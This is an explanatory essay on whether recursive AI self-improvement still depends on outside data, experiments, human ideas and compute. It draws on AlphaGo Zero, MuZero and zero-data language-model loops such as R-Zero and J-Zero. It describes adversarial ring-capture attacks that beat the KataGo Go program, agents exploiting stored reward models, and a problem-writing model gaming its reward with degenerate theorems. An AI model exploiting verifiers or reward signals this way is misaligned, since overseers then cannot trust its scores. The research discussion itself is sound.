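# How to tell whether AI self-improvement still depends on new data, physical experiments or human ideas

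## What a self-improvement loop takes in from outside

In a self-improvement loop, AI systems help to produce better AI systems, which then help to produce the next ones. Researchers usually call this recursive self-improvement. Parts of such a loop now run inside the companies that build the leading models, where AI systems write most of the code and carry out many of the experiments. People and the physical world still supply some of the loop's inputs, and nobody yet knows how much of that supply it could lose without slowing down. The answer affects how fast AI could advance, because waiting for laboratory results or human decisions would hold back a loop that could otherwise run as fast as its computers allow.

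The idea of a self-improvement loop goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes the core of his argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Ord describes the implied chain as AI₁ creating AI₂, AI₂ creating AI₃, and so on.

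Good's argument is about who designs the machines, but he thought that getting started would take more than design. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) held that people would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and that machines would do all the designing only later. In an earlier version, Good (1962) imagined people educating the machine and teaching it its own construction before asking it for a "far more economical and larger machine". The process therefore needs teachers at the start and somebody to build the larger machine. The argument leaves open whether the tenth machine in the chain would need anything new of that sort.

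### How a laboratory improves a model today

Today's leading models are neural networks, programs with a vast number of adjustable values that a training procedure tunes on examples. Making a better one takes a series of steps, some of which depend heavily on the outside world and others hardly at all.

A self-improvement loop begins with an idea, such as a change to the network's design, a different mix of training data or a new kind of exercise for the model to practise on. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, separates engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing the training) from research (deciding what to try and interpreting the results). In research, people are still better than the models at judging which problems are worth the effort, which results are sound and when to give up on an approach. In one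 April 2026 project, Claude agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Humans now contribute mostly direction and review to coding, and Anthropic reports that review has become a bottleneck.

A person or an AI agent then tests the idea in smaller runs before the laboratory uses it in a large one. The computing power used for these tests is called research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

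Training data is the most obvious outside input. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that progress has historically relied on internet text and demonstrations by human experts. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to demonstrate anything useful to a system that outperforms them. In mathematics and coding, laboratories have partly worked around these limits by having the model generate its own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. In a field like biology, Chan and colleagues expect that advances may have to rely on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier or more expensive.

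The full training run follows and can take three months or more. If the laboratory has already chosen the training data, no new information about the world comes in during the run.

After that, the laboratory has to find out whether the new model is any better, which requires a verifier, meaning whatever decides whether an output is right. A verifier can be the rules of a game, a program that runs code, a proof checker, a laboratory assay or a person. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word for checkers with a guarantee of soundness and calls the others judges. The wider sense is more useful for tracing where a loop gets its signal, since a person and a proof checker can play the same role.

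No loop can do without that post. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show why with a short calculation. Let Q be the distribution of outputs that the current model produces, and train a successor R only to imitate samples from Q. The successor's expected loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q), the entropy of Q, is a constant that training the successor cannot change, and D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far R departs from Q. The divergence reaches zero only when R equals Q. So the best possible pupil is an exact copy of the teacher. A successor that is actually better needs some rule for preferring certain outputs to others, and imitation does not contain one.

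Last, someone decides which changes to keep and build into the next model. Chen and colleagues grade loops by who does this. In some, a person reviews each change. In others, an automatic signal scores the changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a fully closed loop, the system applies its own improvements with no human review. Nearly all the papers in the survey fall in the middle grade.

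### Data, experiments and ideas, as stocks and as flows

An outside input is anything the loop needs but does not make by its own computation. The chain above has three main ones. Fresh real-world data means records of what people write and do, or of what sensors pick up. Results of physical experiments are what someone learns by acting on the world, for instance by making a protein and measuring whether it binds. Human design ideas include the choice of architecture, training task and problem, and the standard for judging whether a result is good. These categories can overlap. For example, when a person rates two answers, the rating is both data and human judgement.

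The constraints on physical experiments include sensing, safety, cost, hardware changes and the need to reset the scene, according to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of self-improvement in robots. Faster computing does not remove any of these constraints.

An input to a self-improvement loop can be a stock, which the loop holds from the start, or a flow, which keeps arriving as the loop runs. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) describes what an agent would need to keep improving in a closed system, one that collects no new information from outside: informative feedback that matches what the outside observer wants, broad enough experience, and enough capacity and resources. If the feedback comes from people rating the agent's answers as it produces them, it is a flow and the system is not closed. If the laboratory instead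 trains a reward model on old ratings and stores it, the feedback becomes a stock and the system is closed. But Schaul warns that an agent can exploit a stored reward model, and that such a model is weak on outputs unlike the ones people rated. The model therefore becomes less reliable as the agent's outputs move away from those.

Other outside inputs remain useful without being renewed. Zenil and colleagues point to chess and Go, where a program can generate essentially all of its own games while the rules and the winning condition stay fixed. A proof checker is similar. In such cases, the human contribution is very small and was made long ago, but the loop can't work without it.

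For the same reason the share of human material in a training set says little about dependence. Zenil and colleagues model each generation as a blend of a fixed outside distribution P and the current model's own output:

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ.

The fraction of the original error that remains is the product of all the factors (1 − αₜ) so far. If the outside share shrinks as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the fraction remaining after t rounds is 1/(t + 1), which goes to zero. If it shrinks as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the fraction remaining approaches one half. The outside share falls towards zero in both cases, so its fall alone doesn't show whether the error will disappear. The equation also fits a laboratory that rereads an archive as well as it fits one that collects new material, so it can't be used to distinguish a fixed stock of outside material from a continuing supply.

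A self-improvement loop working from a fixed stock of data can still compute consequences implicit in that data, as when someone factors a large number, and there may be a great many of them. It cannot add information about an outside mechanism beyond what the data and background knowledge contain. Zenil and colleagues base this limit on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. The limit matters most when the missing fact is physical, such as how an untested molecule behaves.

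### Why compute is a disputed fourth input

Chips and electricity also come from outside the loop, and researchers treat them differently depending on their question. Cunningham and colleagues keep training compute constant in their basic model, then let it grow in a richer one, where better AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips. Chan and colleagues hold the stock of compute roughly constant because they are asking whether software advances alone could drive the loop. A laboratory can use an improved model almost immediately, but new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. In Anthropic's scenario of fully automated AI research, the pace depends on how much compute is available, or on how fast the systems find ways to use it more efficiently.

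A training run is also an experiment on physical machines. The code and data largely determine the result, but nobody knows it until the machines have done the work. Small runs can stand in for large ones only up to a point. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed because small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, yet researchers can already extrapolate some things from very small runs. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

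It seems most sensible to count the information gained from a training run as the loop's own product, since computation produces it, and to treat the chips as a capacity whose size has to be stated. Claiming that a loop needs nothing from outside is incomplete without stating whether its compute stayed fixed or grew.

### Four claims that people run together

Discussions of self-improvement tend to mix up the following:

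- AI does most of the work of AI research.
- AI progress is accelerating.
- The acceleration sustains itself while outside inputs stay fixed.
- The loop needs no fresh input of a given kind.

A hypothetical laboratory has 200 researchers, and its models write nearly all the code and run nearly all the experiments. For three years, the models improve by the same amount each year because all the experiments share a fixed supply of chips. Progress isn't accelerating, even though AI does most of the work. The laboratory then starts doubling its chips every year, and the yearly gains grow. When it stops buying chips, the gains level off, so the purchases caused the acceleration. Some years later, the laboratory keeps both its staff and its chips fixed, and the yearly gains grow anyway. The acceleration now sustains itself, but the same 200 people still tell the models which problems to work on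 each day. Without them, progress might halt within weeks.

Self-sustaining acceleration, a term from Cunningham and colleagues, means AI progress that keeps speeding up with a constant supply of human labour, compute and other outside inputs. Whether a loop meets this condition depends on how strongly each gain contributes to the next, which researchers try to estimate with economic models.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that growing AI participation does not demonstrate a sustained process of improvement, and that even an autonomous loop may rely on human resources, so one has to specify how much people do and where. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) finds that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. More chips or more human effort can produce fast progress without such a loop, and the loop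 may start too slowly for anyone to notice. Cunningham and colleagues criticize Good on similar grounds, arguing that machines that design machines need not cause an intelligence explosion if ideas get harder to find or some part of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

A self-improvement loop can need few people and still depend on the outside world. Zenil and colleagues describe an automated scientist that reads instruments, runs experiments and submits its conjectures to independent checks. It might need almost no human labour, but it would stop learning about its subject if someone disconnected the instruments.

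### Decoupling

A self-improvement loop is decoupled from an outside input if it would keep improving at about the same rate after that input stopped. A rising benchmark score cannot establish decoupling if the input was still arriving during the period measured. For example, if a model gains ten points a year while experts send in new problems every month, it might gain ten without them, or two. Finding out requires a withholding test, in which researchers stop one input, leave the others unchanged and compare the rate of improvement with that of an unrestricted run.

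A list of a loop's inputs doesn't show which ones it depends on, since an input can arrive every day and make no difference. Zenil and colleagues note that a large body of real data may correct very little if it repeats what the model already represents. The number of people involved doesn't show how much the loop depends on them, either. Burtsev distinguishes a model's autonomy from what he calls operational closure, the fraction of the potential gain from better AI that makes it through the development process to the successor. Closure can be high with many people involved, provided they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently.

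A loop can be partly decoupled from an outside input. If the yearly gain falls from ten points to seven when the expert problems stop, those problems accounted for about 30% of the loop's pace. The length of the stoppage matters too, because a loop can keep improving for a while on inputs it has already collected. Ord stresses the generation time, which is how long one pass around the feedback loop takes. If training runs last three months or more, cutting off an input for a month may have no visible effect, even if the loop would stall two generations later.

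A loop can depend on one input and not another, so each has to be checked separately. A loop that proves theorems with a proof checker might continue without new human writing but stall without people to say which theorems are worth proving. A loop that designs drugs could conceivably do without human ideas and still need every assay. One input can also replace another. An AI laboratory that stops buying expert demonstrations may ask its staff to write more automatic tests, in which case the loop still depends on people, but for tests instead of demonstrations.

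## AlphaGo Zero: learning Go without human games

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that had learned partly from records of human games, beat one of the world's best players. A year later its makers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a stronger program, AlphaGo Zero, without using any human games. AlphaGo Zero is a narrow kind of self-improvement loop, because it improved only its play, not its own design. But the researchers removed one outside input, human games, and measured the effect.

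### From human games to self-play

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained AlphaGo to imitate people. A neural network learned from 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's move, and was right 57% of the time on positions it had not trained on. The researchers then improved a copy of the network through self-play (games against versions of itself) until the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Another network learned from self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position.

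During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks with tree search, which looks ahead by trying out many possible continuations. The original imitation network was more useful in this search than the improved copy. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training had narrowed the copy's choices to one.

AlphaGo Zero starts from random play. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe it, a single network takes a board position s and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move in self-play, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At each step of a simulation it picks the move a with the highest value of

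Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average estimate for the positions simulations have reached through that move, P is the network's initial probability for it, and N is the number of times simulations have tried it. The search therefore begins with moves that have a high P and shifts towards those that lead to good positions. The number of visits to each move determines a new set of probabilities, π, which usually selects much stronger moves than p.

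The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p,

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme network values. The first term falls as the network gets better at predicting winners, and the second as its initial probabilities move closer to the search's. The improved network guides the next round of search, which produces better moves to learn from.

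AlphaGo Zero avoids the limit in Zenil and colleagues' calculation, where a successor that only imitates its predecessor can at best equal it. Its network learns to match its predecessor with 1,600 simulations of lookahead added, and it corrects its estimates using the results of finished games. A new version takes over generating the data only if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current best.

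### Comparing human games with self-play

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from the online server and paired it with the same kind of search.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 3 days |
| Source of data | Amateur games from a server | 4.9 million games against itself |
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
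| Error in predicting winners of professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Ahead at first | Ahead within 24 hours |

(The paper's main text gives the human-trained network the advantage in predicting winners, but its data table shows the reverse.)

*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) puts the crossover in playing strength at about 20 hours and the eventual gap at about 500 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their game results. A player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of the time, and one with a 500-point lead wins about 95%.

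The self-play network was worse than the network trained on human games at predicting professionals' moves, but much better at winning. If the benchmark had been agreement with experts, removing human games would have lowered the score. A withholding test therefore needs a measure that doesn't favour the withheld input.

The comparison works as a withholding test because the two networks had the same design and only one was trained on human games. If those games had contained something that self-play could not replace, the network trained without them should have levelled off below the other.

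A rise in strength alone could not have shown whether AlphaGo needed human games. In DeepMind's tournament, the October 2015 version of AlphaGo was rated 3,144, the version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 was rated 3,739, and AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, was rated 4,858. All three had trained on human games, so the gain of more than 1,700 points would look the same whether those games were essential or useless.

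Much of the margin in AlphaGo Zero's best-known victory may have come from better human design rather than from learning without human games. After three days of training, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, but that version also had an older network design. To measure how much the design mattered, Silver and colleagues trained several designs on one fixed set of self-play games. Switching to a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

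The controlled comparison is also incomplete, because the human-trained network did no self-play and so neither run had both inputs. AlphaGo Master comes closest to a run with both, since it started from human games and then used the same self-play method and network design as AlphaGo Zero. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. This suggests that starting from human games brought no lasting benefit, though Master also used handcrafted features that AlphaGo Zero lacked, and these may have weakened it.

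The two networks also differed in how much computing power they needed. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), AlphaGo Zero used around 2,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, just to generate its games. The human-trained network learned from an existing archive, so it didn't have to generate any. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes self-play as substituting computing power for data, which seems right. The experiment shows that Go programs can do without human games if they have enough chips, but it doesn't show what would have happened with a fixed amount of computing power.

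### What people still supplied

The rules were the most important remaining input. The search used them as a simulator, to work out which moves were legal and what the board would look like after each one. They also served as a verifier, determining when a game was over and who had won. The researchers chose a scoring system suited to computers, because human scoring conventions can be ambiguous if players stop before settling the boundaries between their territories.

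People also supplied the tree search, a network design borrowed from image recognition, and the fact that Go's rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected. The program used this symmetry to turn each position into eight training examples. An automatic procedure tuned the search settings using a preliminary run. People chose the network's size and when to stop training, but no one intervened once training had started.

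AlphaGo Zero trained with a fixed stock of human design ideas. Self-play removed the need for human games, but progress from one program to the next still depended on new human ideas, including changes to the network that were worth about 1,200 Elo points. The route to AlphaGo Zero was not obvious in advance either. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that earlier self-play programs did not lead directly to it, and that the more complicated AlphaGo came first.

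Two successors to AlphaGo Zero relied on less human input. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which dropped the rotations and reflections, the 55% check and nearly all tuning for particular games. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same method, but still had perfect knowledge of the rules. The final version of the paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reports that AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Self-play could evidently make up for the lost symmetries, but it again took a great deal of computing, with 5,000 TPUs generating the games.

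*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which removed the rules from the search by replacing the simulator with a neural network that learned to predict the consequences of moves. Its simulations could include illegal moves or continue after the game had ended. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go.

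MuZero planned its moves without a game simulator, which Schrittwieser and colleagues describe as learning without knowledge of the rules. A real game environment still listed the legal moves at the actual position, updated the board after each move and served as the verifier by reporting the winner.

The learned simulator also worked less well outside board games. In Go, MuZero kept benefiting from searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training. Across 57 Atari video games, the benefit of longer searches levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, probably because the learned model was less accurate there.

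### How much carries over from Go

Go's verifier is complete, meaning it can score any finished game, and it takes almost no compute to run. It scored millions of AlphaGo Zero's games correctly without human review. Self-play also provides an opponent of suitable strength at every stage, because the opponent improves along with the player.

Most tasks have neither advantage. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* describes self-play as limited to problems where competition between two agents generates the data needed to solve them. Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped in *AlphaGo Zero* that similar techniques might help with other structured problems, such as protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. A program can propose a new material as easily as a Go move, but to find out whether the material is strong, someone has to make and test it or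 rely on a simulation that may be wrong. Language models that practise on tasks they set themselves need a source of suitable tasks and a way to check the answers.

The more basic reason that removing human games worked is that everything worth knowing about good play in Go follows from the rules. Human games record what people had worked out from those rules over thousands of years, so they saved effort but contained no facts about Go that enough computation could not recover. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human corner sequences, and later in training it more often played variations that professionals had not known. Zenil and colleagues' limit implies that computation cannot always recover experimental results in this way.

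### Superhuman programs with exploitable weaknesses

Later work found serious gaps in what a Go program had learned through self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

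The opponent plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. Its most effective attack is to set up a position in which KataGo lets it capture a large ring of stones. This attack still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. It also works on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts have learned to use it unaided.

KataGo beats professionals, the opponent beats KataGo and amateurs beat the opponent, so no set of ratings fits all the results. The AlphaGo Zero team had already dealt with a milder ratings problem. They included AlphaGo's matches against two human professionals when calculating Elo scores, because the programs' ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high.

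KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack, and added more as online players found new variants. People were again supplying Go knowledge to a self-play program. The original attack stopped working, but in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new ring attack that won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with KataGo searching heavily. They also built a Go program with a different type of network, and it lost 78% of its games to a similar attack. Self-play is therefore a likely cause, since a program that only plays itself may never explore the positions that both sides misjudge. These results don't show that human games would have prevented the weakness.

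The rules of Go can identify the winner of any finished game, so the verifier did not cause the failure. But the rules do not determine which games the program plays in training, and training does not correct a mistake that never makes the program lose one of those games.

Tseng and colleagues then added attacks to KataGo's training. In each of nine rounds, an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against what it found. By the end, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained against. But a newly trained attacker, using less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo used a moderate amount of search, and 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much. A score from inside a self-improvement loop can therefore be accurate for the challenges the loop generates but badly wrong for others. Checking it requires a tester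 who can choose new challenges and train new attacks after the loop ends.

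## Language models that write their own training tasks

A language model cannot simply copy AlphaGo Zero's self-play, because it has no rulebook to check its answers and no evenly matched opponent. Since 2025, several research groups have built substitutes for both. In their systems, a language model writes problems, attempts them, and learns from the attempts that pass an automatic check. The groups call this learning from "zero data".

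The "zero" refers only to the last stage of training. Each system starts from a base model, a network that has already learned to predict the next word in a vast body of mostly human text. The experiments therefore measure how far a model trained on a fixed stock of human writing can improve once people stop giving it new problems and answers.

### Absolute Zero Reasoner: puzzles about programs

The best-known system is the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built around short Python programs. A program turns an input into an output, and the model practises working out whichever of the three is missing:

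- Given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
- Given the program and the output, it finds an input that would produce it.
- Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, it writes the program.

One model sets the problems and solves them. To set one of the first two kinds, it looks at a few of its earlier problems and writes a new program and input that should differ from them. Python then runs the program. The system discards the problem if the program crashes, uses a forbidden software package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the program's output completes the problem and provides the answer key, so the model can set problems it cannot yet solve.

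The model then attempts the problem several times, and Python checks each attempt. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. The reward for setting the problem depends on the average success rate, r̄:

reward = 1 − r̄ if r̄ is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r̄ is exactly 0 or 1.

The model gets no reward for writing a problem that it always or never solves. It gets a larger reward for a problem it solves once in eight attempts than for one it solves half the time. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, then updates the model as both writer and solver of problems. The process began with a single program that returns its input unchanged.

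Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on nine mathematics and programming benchmarks. A coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with seven billion parameters (adjustable values), improved its average score from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Larger models gained more overall, with increases of 5.7 points at three billion parameters, 10.2 at seven billion and 13.2 at fourteen billion. On tasks like those used in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the larger two were still improving.

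This is weaker evidence than DeepMind's comparison in Go, because the rival models differed in training method and starting point as well as in data. The order reversed on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where human-selected problems added 4.5 points and self-made ones added 3.2. When Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen's general-purpose base model, self-play raised its score from 39.8 to 46.8, while Alibaba's own further-trained version scored 46.7. Self-play brought the model about as far as ordinary training had, which is impressive without human problems, but it did not show progress beyond what human data could achieve.

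Another result suggests that much of the gain relied on abilities the base model already had. When the researchers prompted the model to write problems but didn't train it to write them, it still reached 45.4, which kept about four-fifths of the gain.

### R-Zero: answers by majority vote

Python cannot check the answer to a mathematics problem written in ordinary words. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the program runner with a vote. It starts with two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them, and trains them in alternating stages.

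In the Challenger's stage, the Solver answers each new question ten times. If p̂ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the Challenger earns

1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when the Solver agrees with itself half the time. The Challenger then writes 8,000 candidate questions, and the system keeps those on which between three and seven of the Solver's ten answers agree. In the Solver's stage, the most common answer serves as the correct one, and the Solver trains to produce it. Nothing in the loop establishes whether that answer is true.

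Huang and colleagues later measured how often it was, using GPT-4o and Gemini, models from OpenAI and Google, as outside checkers. For a Qwen model with four billion parameters, the rounds went as follows:

| Round | Mathematics average | Change | Labels correct, by GPT-4o | Labels correct, by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | | | |
| 1 | 48.1 | +5.5 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | +0.4 | 69% | 56% |
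| 3 | 49.1 | +0.6 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | −2.6 | | 42% |

More than four-fifths of the three-round gain came in the first round. The eight-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, gaining 4.21, 0.45 and 0.85 points in successive rounds, according to the *R-Zero* project page. Someone who compared only the scores before round one and after round three would have thought the loop was working well.

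Worsening labels can't be the whole explanation for the decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after round one, when 71% of its labels were correct, whereas the four-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% of its labels were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also reduces variety. *R-Diverse*, a later paper on the same problem, supports this with its finding that the questions look varied but keep repeating the same underlying patterns. R-Zero's penalty compares questions only within a batch, so a pattern can disappear in one round and come back in another.

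Using separate models to write and answer the questions worked better than using one model for both. The single model's score peaked after the first round, and its label accuracy fell from 63% to 34%. A model that writes its own questions may be overconfident about the things it gets wrong.

Huang and colleagues also compared R-Zero's questions with a human-labelled set, which comes closer to a withholding test. Across the seven mathematics benchmarks, the average score was 0.6 points higher with the human set than with R-Zero's questions, and 1.1 points higher with a mixture. The best order was R-Zero first and the human set second, which beat the human set alone by 2.35 points. Over a short run, R-Zero's questions replaced most, but not all, of the value of the human ones.

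### Successors that lasted longer

The strongest successors of 2026 report runs of ten and 200 rounds, but these numbers are hard to compare because a round can be any size. R-Zero's four rounds contain only 60 updates to the Solver, and ten rounds of J-Zero contain 150.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to tasks with no agreed answer key, such as creative writing, by adding a third model, a Judge, that scores the Solver's answers. A Judge that never changes limits the Solver's progress, because the Solver eventually improves until the Judge can no longer tell good answers from better ones. Training the Judge on its own scores would only reinforce its biases. Chu and colleagues instead train it on pairs of answers, inferring which is better from how the models produced them. They assume that the Solver answers better than the Challenger, which has not been trained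 to answer, and that an answer assembled from smaller subtasks is better than one written in a single go.

J-Zero's average score rose through all ten rounds that the computing budget allowed, from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. In the same study, R-Zero and a related system peaked at round two. With a frozen Judge, J-Zero levelled off after about three rounds but still achieved roughly 80% of the full system's gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. Updating the Judge therefore mattered more on open-ended tasks, where no other check was available.

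The assumptions behind the pairs were sometimes wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, used as an outside checker, preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of first-round pairs, but in 70–80% of later pairs. The other kind of pair was more reliable in early rounds than in later ones, so the Judge always had one usable signal.

The longest run is in formal mathematics. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. One copy of the model, the Solver, attempts the proofs. For each unsolved theorem, a second copy, the Conjecturer, writes a simpler, related one for the Solver to practise on. A third copy, the Guide, scores each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. Over 200 rounds, the fraction of theorems solved kept rising, towards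 a projected limit 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems.

The researchers then removed parts of the system. Without the Guide, the Conjecturer drifted into writing long statements that strung alternatives together with "or", which made up more than 80% of its output. The Solver could prove many of them, but this helped less with the real targets, and the projected limit fell from 67.1% to 65.5%. When the researchers also hid the unsolved theorems, the Conjecturer had to invent practice problems freely. It produced many difficult ones, but the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. This version comes closest to a model teaching itself from nothing, and its extra problems did not help with the goal people had set.

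*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found a different limit on Python-based loops, using a system much like the Absolute Zero Reasoner. The model had to predict what a short program would print, and began at 14% accuracy. Accuracy rose to about 70% with a filter that admitted only programs that gave the same output twice. Without the filter, it fell below 1% under every reward scheme, even when Python's output served as the answer key. The model had started to write programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the machine running them, so there was no stable answer to learn.

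Even with the filter, the model eventually ran out of useful new problems. It improved quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly for another 280 as it replayed old problems, and then stopped improving. By then, fewer than 1% of its new problems qualified for training, because hardly any were at a difficulty from which it could still learn. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside problems from time to time, which would make training depend again on a continuing supply of human problems instead of a fixed set.

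Other groups have found that some outside material helps. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) added a small set of human-labelled examples to R-Zero's method and, with an eight-billion-parameter model, scored 3.0 points higher than R-Zero in mathematics. *SPADE* (2026) describes another system, PasoDoble, that kept improving past R-Zero's plateau by drawing its problems from pretraining text.

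In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank the signals that such loops learn from, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's evaluation of its own work at the bottom. They find stronger demonstrated self-improvement with higher-ranked signals. The systems here roughly fit that ranking, since the Lean system ran longest and majority voting failed soonest. But the Lean system also had thousands of human-chosen targets and far more computing power, so its checker may be only part of the reason it ran longest.

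### What zero data leaves out

All four of the main systems needed more from outside than their own problems:

| System | Source of problems | Check on answers | Other models used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Itself, starting from one trivial program | Python | None |
| R-Zero | Itself, following a human-written prompt | Majority vote | None |
| J-Zero | Itself, following a human-written prompt | Learned Judge | An existing reward model, as the starting point for the Judge |
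| Bailey and colleagues' system | Variations on human theorems | Lean | GPT-5 mini to discard faulty theorems, GPT-4.1 mini to write examples for the Guide |

The base model is by far the largest of these inputs. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, or word fragments, according to its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Zhao and colleagues' results show that the base model's training data matters. Their coding model started 3.6 points behind the general-purpose one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead after the same self-play, apparently because its training data contained more human-written code.

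People also steered the loops through instructions. R-Zero prompts the Challenger to write competition problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and lists the fields of mathematics to choose from. Bailey and colleagues read the practice theorems from a long trial run, identified flaws, and then wrote instructions telling the Guide to mark down theorems with those flaws. They supplied their expert judgement about what makes a good problem once, and the system reused it for 200 rounds.

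Benchmarks are a less obvious input. Chu and colleagues don't train on the benchmark questions, but they stop training each system when its average benchmark score begins to fall and keep the version from just before the drop. A loop without human-made tests would need another way to detect when performance starts to fall.

The last column of the table covers distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Bailey and colleagues used it on a small scale. They trained on 2,048 examples of correctly formatted Guide scores written by GPT-4.1 mini, which raised the share of usable scores from 55% to more than 99%. J-Zero relied more on outside training, because its Judge began as a reward model that other researchers had trained on preferences collected with help from both people and AI.

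Distillation can make a loop look independent of people while it imports what people taught someone else's model. It also can't advance the strongest model, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, that model's developer has no stronger one to learn from. A small model that catches up through distillation is therefore poor evidence that the leading model could advance in the same way. Auditing a loop requires tracing where each synthetic example came from, including those already in the base model's training data. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen3's pretraining data included trillions of tokens generated by earlier Qwen models.

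### Model collapse and the case for keeping old data

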